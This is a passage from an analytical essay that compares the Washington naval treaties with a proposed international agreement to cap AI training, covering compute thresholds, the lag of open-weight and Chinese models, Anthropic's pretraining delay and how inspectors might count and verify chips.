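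The number of chips a training run needs roughly indicates who could carry it out. The table assumes that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum speed at a precision common in training. The draft agreement puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,250 each.

| Training compute | Rule at this level | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Price of the chips |
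|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Disclosure in California | 96,000 | $3 billion |
| 10^25 | Risk assessment in the EU | 9,600 | $300 million |
| 10^24 | Ban in the draft agreement | 960 | $30 million |
| 10^22 | Approval in the draft agreement | 10 | $300,000 |

At least five American developers could manage the first of these. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. Even SpaceXAI would have needed less than a sixth of its capacity for a month.

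Far more organisations, including rich universities, many governments and thousands of companies, could spend $30 million on chips or rent them for less. By May 2025 developers had trained at least 324 models using more than 10^23 operations each, according to Epoch AI. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of training such a model at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A run of 10^22 operations might cost a tenth as much, which a small start-up can afford.

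The draft agreement would therefore also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations, but about five years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could break the rule on approval fairly easily, but would struggle to break the ban. But a limit low enough to provide this safety margin also binds every owner of a modest cluster, including many who have no interest in building a frontier model.

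The draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because better methods could produce more dangerous models within the same limit. A researcher with only a few chips can develop such a method and publish it from any country, so a rule on research needs the help of more governments than a rule on large data centres.

### When a government can answer for its firms

Four governments could have signed for all twelve developers in Epoch's data, one fewer than signed at Washington. Seven of the developers were American, three were Chinese, one was French and one was Saudi. The American government's signature could cover all seven of its developers, provided that it had the legal power to restrain them and was willing to use it.

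The EU has gone furthest in acquiring legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions.

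The number of companies the Commission questioned depended on the subject. It asked more than 30 how they complied with copyright rules, but asked only some developers of the most advanced models about security, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It left other developers out of the security questions because officials were already in close contact with them.

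Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), the AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. The Commission can therefore put pressure on an American or Chinese developer without its government's consent. The Washington powers had similar influence over other navies because they supplied them with ships, whereas the EU's influence comes from its value as a market. The EU's influence is weaker for an agreement on training, since a developer could train a model in Texas and never offer it in Europe.

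The American government's position is less settled. The accord that six firms signed at the White House in September is voluntary. California can regulate companies but cannot make treaties. If an American president promised a cap on training, other governments would want a federal law or another enforceable rule backing it. China has required companies to register many public AI services with its regulators since 2023, but those rules mainly concern what the public can use and do not cap training.

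Governments also have less commercial control over AI than they had over battleships, which only governments bought. OpenAI has around a billion users and would keep most of its business if the government cancelled every contract. A cap would have to override the firms' customers and investors, so political will matters more than it did for shipyards.

It helps that many developers rent their chips from other companies. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. All five are American, so the US government could require them to refuse or report very large training runs. If they put the chips in another country, though, that country's government also has a say in how they are used. The countries that matter therefore include any that could host a large data centre, even if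 they have no developer of their own. Finke expects the first signatories to press such countries to sign, and thinks all of them probably would in the end.

### What published weights add to the count

Developers of open-weight models include DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Mistral, Meta and Nvidia, and OpenAI has published some weights. A government can forbid its developers to publish weights, just as it can forbid them to train models, so open-weight developers add few parties that an agreement would have to bind. But each government's participation matters more, because if five of six governments stopped publication and the sixth did not, everyone in the world could download the sixth country's model. By contrast, a country that ignored a cap on training would not automatically give every other country the result.

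Many more firms build products on published models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* points out that regulation could reach companies that modify a model, for example by adding software around it before offering it to users. Epoch's figures leave these companies out, counting Meta's Llama 3.1 405B once however many versions other people have made. Epoch AI expected the EU to do much the same, treating a modified version separately only if it significantly changed the risk. This keeps the law manageable, but a firm can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, so no threshold on training compute would identify the firms that do this.

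Individuals can run some of these models at home. Models that fit on consumer graphics cards match what frontier models could do a year or less earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Larger open-weight models need better hardware but are closer to the frontier. GLM-5.3, the best of them on tests of cyber capability, trails closed models by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

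The draft agreement's strict limits would still leave a gap, because no treaty can recall the existing copies of published models. Operators of large data centres would have to use monitored facilities, but someone running a published model on a single computer would remain far below the limit of 16 chips. The draft allows this because it is meant to preserve access to current AI. The gap would be a serious weakness only if current models were already too dangerous to circulate freely.

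### Limits on training and limits on use

Two views are common. One is that only the United States and China would have to be bound, because they have most of the developers and chips. The other is that the spread of published models has made any list of parties useless. Each view is reasonable for some purposes.

| Purpose of the agreement | Who would have to comply | Governments needed |
|---|---|---|
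| Cap the largest new training runs | About a dozen developers, and the companies that rent chips to them | The United States and China at first |
| Ban all training above 10^24 | Anyone who can obtain about a thousand advanced chips | Nearly every country with large data centres |
| Stop publication of new frontier weights | Developers that publish, or might start to | Every country with a capable publisher |
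| Restrict military uses | Armed forces | The countries whose forces could gain from the use |
| Prevent misuse of weights already published | Anyone with a suitable computer | All of them, and even that would not be enough |

The two-party view fits the first purpose well, especially for an agreement meant to last only a few years. The draft agreement would begin with a council of just the United States and China, partly because an agreement is easier to amend when fewer governments have to approve the change. But according to the draft, a halt must eventually extend to every country, because a deal between the two alone would fail when the next developer caught up.

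The opposite view is right about misuse of published weights, but that does not mean no limit on AI can work. Published weights give users that model's capabilities and whatever they can add cheaply, but not the 96,000 chips for a larger training run. A cap could therefore still delay capabilities that no published model has.

Published weights also do not prevent governments from restricting their own armed forces. The ban on blinding lasers, as Lamberth and Scharre describe it, prohibits weapons designed to cause permanent blindness but does not limit the power of a laser or try to control the technology. Similarly, nuclear-armed governments could promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch their weapons, even if millions of people had the same models on their computers. Such a promise would need only nine parties, though each would find it hard to check that the others were keeping it.

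Private misuse is different because the users include people whom no government has authorised or even identified. Each government can prosecute offenders at home, and a treaty could help police forces work together across borders. But a criminal group needs only one copy of a model's weights and somewhere to run it. However many countries signed, governments would also have to prepare for attacks, for example by repairing vulnerable software.

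## How fast could outsiders catch up, in battleships and in AI?

An agreement can leave out many countries and developers and still be worth having if they are far enough behind its members. The catch-up lag, the time a follower takes to match what a leader could already do, matters more than the number of outsiders. Members can hold back for five years if twenty outside countries are all five years behind, but for only six months if even one is six months behind. Additional outsiders matter mainly because one of them might catch up faster than the rest.

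The arithmetic is simple if followers keep up their own pace. Suppose that the members lead by six months. If they stop work entirely, the nearest follower draws level in six months. If they continue at half speed, it draws level in twelve, and in that time the members make six months' progress. Either way, they have postponed new capabilities by six months. More generally, members who lead by L months and work at a fraction r of their normal speed have

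L/(1 − r)

months before the follower catches them. They lose 1 − r of a month's progress every month, so the total delay comes to L whatever speed they choose. Leaders acting alone can buy a delay as long as their lead, but no longer.

### Building a battleship

Outsiders could not overtake the treaty navies quickly, because even the best yards took years to build a battleship.

| Ship | Keel laid | Completed | Months | Cost |
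|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nelson* (Britain) | December 1922 | September 1927 | 56 | £7.5 million |
| *King George V* (Britain) | January 1937 | December 1940 | 47 | £7.4 million |
| *North Carolina* (United States) | October 1937 | April 1941 | 41 | $77 million |
| *Yamato* (Japan) | November 1937 | December 1941 | 49 | ¥138 million |

These times do not include design work. Japanese designers started work on the *Yamato* in the autumn of 1934 and settled the final plans in March 1937.

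A country that had not built a battleship recently needed much longer. The Soviet Union, which had completed none since 1917, laid down the *Sovetsky Soyuz* in Leningrad in July 1938 and began three sister ships over the next two years. Each would have displaced about 58,000 tons, far above the limit the Soviet government had promised Britain it would observe in 1937. After three years the *Sovetsky Soyuz* was only about a fifth complete, partly because Soviet steelworks struggled to make the thickest armour. An American yard had nearly finished the *North Carolina* in the same time. Work on the Soviet ships stopped when Germany invaded in 1941, and none was ever finished.

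### Two years' notice

At the building speeds in the table, a party that followed the Washington rules during its two years' notice and then laid down a forbidden ship would complete it 65 to 80 months after giving notice. Japan took longer. It gave notice in December 1934 and completed the *Yamato* almost exactly seven years later.

Notice was useful even against a party that cheated. If Japan had started the *Yamato* on the day it gave notice, it would have completed the ship in January 1939, about two years after the treaty expired. The other navies would have had until then to respond, and one new ship could not have overturned the balance between fleets.

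Britain used the notice period to design and order new battleships. It laid down the *King George V* on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. The Americans started the *North Carolina* eight days before the Japanese started the *Yamato*, but completed it eight months sooner.

The clause worked because building a battleship took about twice as long as the notice period. A similar clause would give much less warning in AI. A developer that already had enough chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Preparing the run and refining the model afterwards would take longer, but the developer could do the preparation during the notice period. It could also run many copies of the finished model at once, whereas a navy had to build its battleships one by one. Two years' notice would be most useful against a country that still had to obtain the chips and build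 the data centre.

### How far behind the followers are

Published estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. Most of these open-weight models are Chinese and most of the closed ones are American, so the estimates also give a rough idea of how far China is behind the United States.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. It compares them on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and counts back to the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts the open-weight model as level if that model comes out ahead in at least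 5 percent of the recalculations. The average lag would have been six months if the open-weight model had needed a higher score outright.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares the most capable released American and Chinese models. It tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

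Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports tests of models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks requires a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the 32-step attack it matched only a model from nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had found lags of six to ten months.

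AISI returned to the question in December 2026 in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new simulated networks, the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

| Estimate | Follower | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General capability | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
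| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 4 months, or 5 from the release of its weights |

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends a good deal on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks but five months behind on AISI's short tasks. On the long attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the frontier even when Anthropic released it seven months earlier. Long tasks may expose weaknesses that short ones miss, but AISI treats results from long tasks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tasks.

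The lag also depends on when it is measured. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a day every day until its next release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag only on release days, using a different index. By that method, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind, because it equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 on the index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

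The time needed to close a gap in scores depends on how quickly scores are rising. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a joint American and British test of hacking ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That very large gap could represent a year's work or a few months'.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their most capable models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise finds closed models more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. The lag in practical use is therefore probably somewhat longer than four months.

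### What shortens the lag

Better algorithms let developers repeat an achievement with less computation than it first took. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24, less than a tenth as many, and released it under six months later. The two models scored 150 and 148 on Epoch's index, a difference within the margin of error. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but the conclusion would change only if that figure were far too high. Navies had no comparable saving, since a second battleship needed about as much steel as the first.

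Followers can also learn from a leader's outputs through distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a more capable model and trains its own model on the answers. This saves much of the work of finding good training material, so some of the apparent gain from better algorithms may come from distillation. It also makes the follower partly dependent on the leader. If the leaders stopped releasing better models, followers would have nothing new to copy and would probably slow down as they caught up. A pause might then last longer than the measured lag suggests.

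Published methods help all developers, and sometimes knowing that a method exists is enough for outsiders to catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining the training in detail. Four months later DeepSeek released a rival model, R1, and described its method in a paper that any developer could use.

Theft could remove the lag in AI. A rival navy that stole the plans of the *Yamato* would have saved some design work, but would still have needed about four years to build the ship. Somebody who steals a model's weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it. Leaders who pause for a year therefore have to protect their best models throughout, or they may lose their lead at once.

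### What lengthens it

China has far less computing power than the United States, and American export controls restrict which chips its developers can buy. A follower can make up part of the shortfall by training models more efficiently, but it also needs chips to test new ideas and serve customers. Even if it can copy last year's best model with little computing power, it may not have enough to build the next one.

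The difference in money is just as large. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Z.ai is not short of money, since investors valued it at about $65 billion in July, roughly ten times its value in January. But Interconnects predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of 2026, and that the effect on their models will appear three to nine months later.

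A company that keeps its best model private for several months also lengthens the lag, because other developers cannot distil a model without access to it. The real lead is hard to judge from outside, since followers may have unreleased models as well.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

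*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all of Anthropic's progress had stopped for six weeks, the company would have lost about a quarter of a six-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one stage of one project and continued its other research. A pause in a single training run is therefore a poor measure of how much an agreement would slow AI.

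Lifland expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day period. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that all these forecasts are very uncertain.

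| | Months |
|---|---|
| Notice of withdrawal from the Washington treaty | 24 |
| Building a battleship in an experienced yard | 41 to 56 |
| From Japan's notice to the completion of the *Yamato* | 84 |
| Measured lag of open-weight and Chinese AI models | About 3 to 8 |
| Amodei's estimate of the usual upper limit of the American lead over China | 6 to 12 |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | At least 1.4 |
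| Estimated effect of that delay on dangerous capabilities | About 0.1 |
| Estimated effect of a waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 2 to 5 |

The longer waiting period could use up most of a six-month lead if only American companies observed it. Amodei (2026) suggests in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Acting alone, American developers could take one extra year without falling behind only if they were a full year ahead, and that lead would not be enough for two.

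Amodei and Lifland draw different conclusions from the short lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, but favours slowing down and seeking coordination with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. The recent measurements support Lifland's point about the lead, but they cannot show how many years alignment research needs.

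### Could the lag grow?

A lag of a few months might grow. Training at the frontier is becoming more expensive, so fewer followers may be able to pay for it. AI could also turn a small lead into a large one by speeding up its own development, if the company with the best model gets the most research out of it. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation.

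The usual measure of lag, which compares the dates when each side reached the same level, would capture only part of this. Suppose that a follower is six months behind in January, when the leader's research doubles in speed and the follower's does not. By the end of the year the leader has made 24 months' progress at the old rate and the follower 12, so the gap has grown from 6 months of progress to 18. The measured lag would be only nine months, because the leader reached the follower's year-end level at the end of March. Yet the follower would need 18 months at its own speed to reach the leader's year-end level, so the leader could safely pause for that long.

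So far there is little sign of such a break. Epoch AI's average gap rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, and the institute thinks the gap has broadly held since then. In July it warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in the spring. By the autumn, Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached the level of a closed model released after those jumps.

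Followers can also use AI in their research, including models they rent from the leaders, so faster research need not benefit only the leaders. The leaders could keep more of the benefit by withholding their best models from customers, but they would lose the revenue that helps pay for the next training run.

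## How does the number of parties affect the detection of cheating?

A government that gives up part of its lead under an agreement needs to know that the other parties are limiting themselves too. Under the Washington treaty, the five naval powers had no inspectors, no right to enter one another's shipyards, and no procedure for judging accusations of cheating. Each government reported on its own ships and watched the other countries' ships.

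### How the navies checked one another

Each government had to notify the other four when it authorised a replacement capital ship or aircraft carrier, when it laid the keel and when it completed the ship. According to the text printed by HM Stationery Office, it also had to name the ship being replaced and give the new ship's tonnage, length and width at the waterline, and average draught (the depth of the hull below the water). It had to give these measurements before building and again on completion. A timetable fixed the years in which the three largest navies could begin new capital ships, so laying a keel in any other year was a violation whatever the ship's size.

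Outsiders could also see the results of the scrapping rules. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, the owner of a ship due for scrapping had to remove or destroy its guns, turrets, ammunition, range-finders and radio equipment, along with either its side armour or its engines. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. Partial disarmament was easier to reverse. The 1930 treaty let Japan keep the battlecruiser *Hiei* for training after removing most of its guns, its armour and some of its boilers. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) notes that Japan rearmed the ship after leaving the treaties.

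Governments also had other sources of information. Legislatures voted money for ships in public, and newspapers reported the debates. Naval attachés, the officers posted to embassies, collected much of the rest. Before the Washington conference, the American Office of Naval Intelligence compiled details of foreign naval spending, building programmes and existing ships, according to CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security. Much of the work was routine. Munson describes the attaché in London sending home press clippings. Codebreaking exposed Japan's negotiating instructions in 1921, but governments could count battleships without it.

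Each of the five governments in the Washington treaty could watch the other four without relying on anyone else's findings, because there were few yards to watch and a capital ship's hull stood in the yard for years. In Japan, only four yards had ever built modern capital ships. Historians know of no capital ship that any of the five governments hid from the others while the treaty was in force.

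### Counting ships and weighing them

Finding out what a ship weighed was much harder. The limits applied to a ship ready for sea but without fuel, and Naval Gazing (2018) points out that no real ship was ever in that condition. An observer could estimate length and width from a photograph, but the draught changed with the load. The German battleship *Bismarck* was about 790 feet long at the waterline and 118 feet wide, so it sank roughly one foot deeper for every 1,900 tons added. Germany understated its weight by about 6,000 tons, which changed the draught by a little over three feet. A full load of fuel weighed more than those 6,000 tons.

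| Ships | Tonnage declared for each | Approximate actual tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese heavy cruisers, *Myoko* and *Takao* classes | 10,000 | Up to 13,000 |
| Japanese light cruisers, *Mogami* class | 8,500 | 11,000 |
| Italian heavy cruisers, *Zara* class | 10,000 | 11,500 |
| American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | 33,000 | 36,000 |
| German battleship *Bismarck* | 35,000 | 41,000 |

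None of these cases led to a serious penalty for any government. The American navy justified its two heavy carriers by a clause that let governments add up to 3,000 tons of protection when they rebuilt existing ships, though it was still converting the carriers from unfinished battlecruisers. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put in to Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and British dockyard staff could tell that it was well over the limit. Britain does not seem to have complained publicly. Britain also accepted Germany's figures for the *Bismarck*. The Anglo-German naval agreement had only two parties, so having few parties did not solve the problem of measuring ships.

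Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, argues that the extra weight of the Japanese cruisers did not increase their number and that there is no sign it decided any battles. The point about numbers holds for heavy cruisers, because the 1930 treaty limited how many each navy could have, but it is weaker for light cruisers, which the treaty limited only by total tonnage. Japan counted its four *Mogami*-class ships as 34,000 tons of its allowance when they really weighed about 44,000, which gave it room for roughly one more cruiser.

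The limits still restrained the countries that broke them. Naval Gazing argues that it was better to face a "10,000-ton" cruiser of 12,000 tons than one of 20,000 tons with 10-inch guns. A ship twice the permitted size would have been hard to pass off as legal, so governments that cheated stayed fairly close to the limit.

Japan's secrecy over the *Yamato* class shows how much a determined government could conceal, although it was not a breach, because the limits had lapsed before work began. The Japanese navy asked parliament to fund three destroyers and a submarine that it did not intend to build, and spent the money on the battleships. The builders at Nagasaki hung a huge rope curtain around the second ship, the *Musashi*. Foreign governments knew that Japan was building battleships, but American intelligence was still underestimating their size during the war.

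### What inspectors would check in AI

Proposals to limit AI training rely on locating chips, because a training run leaves little trace outside the building where it happens. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that chips in monitored data centres are not used for anything forbidden.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all the most advanced processors. Three firms make the specialised memory these processors need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Adding Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands as parties could make cheating easier to detect, because they could supply records showing where chips, memory and machines had gone, and would add few large data centres to inspect.

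Existing chips are harder to account for. Of about 20.2 million leading AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each. The naval powers did not have this problem because they began with a list of every capital ship.

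Most of the largest data centres are easy to find. By late November 2026, Epoch AI had used satellite images and building permits to describe 99 AI data centres. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had computing power equal to about 1.5 million H100 chips. In September, the list had 86 sites, which held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also calculates that just five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. The 99 sites are not many more than the seventy capital ships that the treaty navies kept in 1922, but they may hold only about half of the world's AI computing power, whereas the seventy ships included most of the world's modern battleships.

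Checking what chips are doing is harder than counting them, just as checking a ship's weight was harder than counting ships. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and the building looks the same from outside. Inspectors might therefore watch the chips with cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, they could have them switched off, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as the reliable last resort.

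Only some of these methods are ready for use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as an established, highly reliable but invasive way to confirm where chips are. A newer idea is to tell an owner at short notice to return particular chips, which would be difficult for anyone who had secretly passed them on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspection usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

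### Sites, pairs and secrets

Adding parties to an agreement can mean more sites to inspect, more pairs of governments that have to trust the findings, and more foreigners with access to secrets. These problems grow at different rates.

The number of sites depends on where the chips are. A country without large data centres adds almost no sites, while Texas alone has 15 of the 99 on Epoch AI's list.

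Inspectors would not have to examine every chip either. Suppose that a cheat has secretly removed M of the N chips it declared. If inspectors ask to see one chip at random, they miss the fraud with probability 1 − M/N. If they ask for s chips, chosen independently, they miss it with probability (1 − M/N)ˢ. For a 90 percent chance of discovering it, they need

s = ln(0.1)/ln(1 − M/N).

Mauricio Baker uses a version of this formula in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. If 10,000 chips are missing out of 20.2 million, the sample size s is about 4,650. Dividing the same chips among twenty countries hardly changes the total number sampled. Inspectors would need a separate sample from each country to be equally sure about all of them, but each sample could be about a twentieth of the size.

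The number of pairs of governments grows much faster than the number of governments. If each of n governments insists on checking all the others itself, n − 1 foreign governments will want to check each chip, and the number of checks rises in proportion. A shared international inspectorate acting for all the parties needs to take each sample only once.

| Parties | Pairs of governments | Chips checked if each government inspects all the others | Chips checked by a shared inspectorate | Governments that must trust the inspectorate |
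|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,650 | 4,650 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 18,600 | 4,650 | 5 |
| 20 | 190 | 88,400 | 4,650 | 20 |

With two parties, a shared inspectorate saves no work and adds an organisation that both have to trust. With twenty, it replaces 190 relationships between pairs of governments with 20, one for each government. It also gives everyone the same evidence, which matters when one party accuses another and the rest have to decide whom to believe. The false alarms discussed earlier would remain a problem, but the inspectorate could investigate each one before anyone retaliated.

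The risk to secrets grows with the number of inspection teams. If each foreign team had a 2 percent chance a year of stealing something important from a given country, that country would face a yearly risk of 2 percent with two parties, 8 percent with five and 32 percent with twenty. With twenty parties, a shared inspectorate would send each country one team instead of nineteen. But its staff would come from many countries, and a spy on the staff might gain access to sites in all of those countries. Such a spy could do more harm in AI than in shipbuilding, since stolen model weights are ready to use.

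### What the nuclear inspectors found

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best-known shared inspectorate. It checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not use their civilian nuclear material to build them. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker. If twenty countries had a hundred data centres between them, and each of the nineteen foreign governments inspected each site once a year, there would be 1,900 visits a year, fewer than the IAEA made. The number of visits therefore does not rule out inspections even if each country sends its own teams, and secrecy is probably the greater obstacle.

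Encouragingly, a 1998 IAEA report found no substantiated case of anyone disclosing the agency's inspection data without permission since 1970. It helps that host governments escort inspectors and examine their equipment, and that some cameras record without transmitting live pictures. Under the treaties between the United States and Russia, the host could put soft covers over missile warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. AI inspectors would need similar methods to check a training run without seeing the model, and Baker considers developing these methods one of the main conditions for a workable agreement.

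The agency has been much better at checking declared sites than at finding secret ones. Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the agency's full safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while bound by the agency's standard agreements, and its inspectors failed to notice. Iraq's programme even used buildings next to declared sites. After that programme was discovered in 1991, many countries gave the agency stronger powers to look for undeclared activity. It still relies on tips from national intelligence services, and in 2021 it had not finished checking for undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted these powers.

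Outsiders and defectors have exposed other violations, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five security arrangements, including the IAEA, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and the American and Russian nuclear treaties. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. The biological weapons convention still lacks inspectors partly because the United States rejected a proposed system that it feared would expose commercial secrets.

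Wasil and colleagues also show that inspections between two governments can easily break down. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in August 2022, and the United States later revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. If countries share an inspectorate, it can keep inspecting the others when one refuses. But an inspectorate cannot punish violations itself. The IAEA reports them to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If an AI inspectorate also relied on the Council, either of these two leading AI powers could block sanctions against itself.

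A shared inspectorate might not satisfy the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would support separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, because each country would suspect the other of hiding chips. The shared body would be most useful to countries without satellites and large intelligence services.

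When a treaty has more than two parties, Baker notes, governments also have to establish who committed a violation, whereas two rivals usually know whom to blame. Analysts still disagree about whether a party to the partial nuclear test ban secretly tested a weapon in 1979. A battleship in a Japanese dock was plainly Japanese, but a training run might take place in Malaysia, on chips that an American company owns and rents to a customer in a third country. Baker thinks inspectors could usually trace a violation through the building, its owner and its host government.

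### Are chips as countable as battleships?

The comparison works best for very large clusters. The table assumes, as before, that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The data centre counts are rough estimates from 2023 and include centres that do no AI work.

| Cluster (H100 chips or equivalent) | Time to perform 10^24 operations | What an outsider could see | Data centres at least this large |
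|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 290 days | Almost nothing; the cluster fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most clusters of 10,000 chips or more if nobody is trying to hide them, though the evidence is thin. In one test, a program that searched satellite images identified every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 chips need, and missed all the smaller ones. A government that tried to hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers who rely on public data.

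A cap on training runs of 10^26 operations would be fairly easy to police today, since a cheater would need about 96,000 chips to finish such a run in a month. The draft agreement's limit of 10^24 is much harder to police, because about 1,000 chips would be enough. The draft would have governments register all clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Registering clusters of 16 to 100 chips could take two years.

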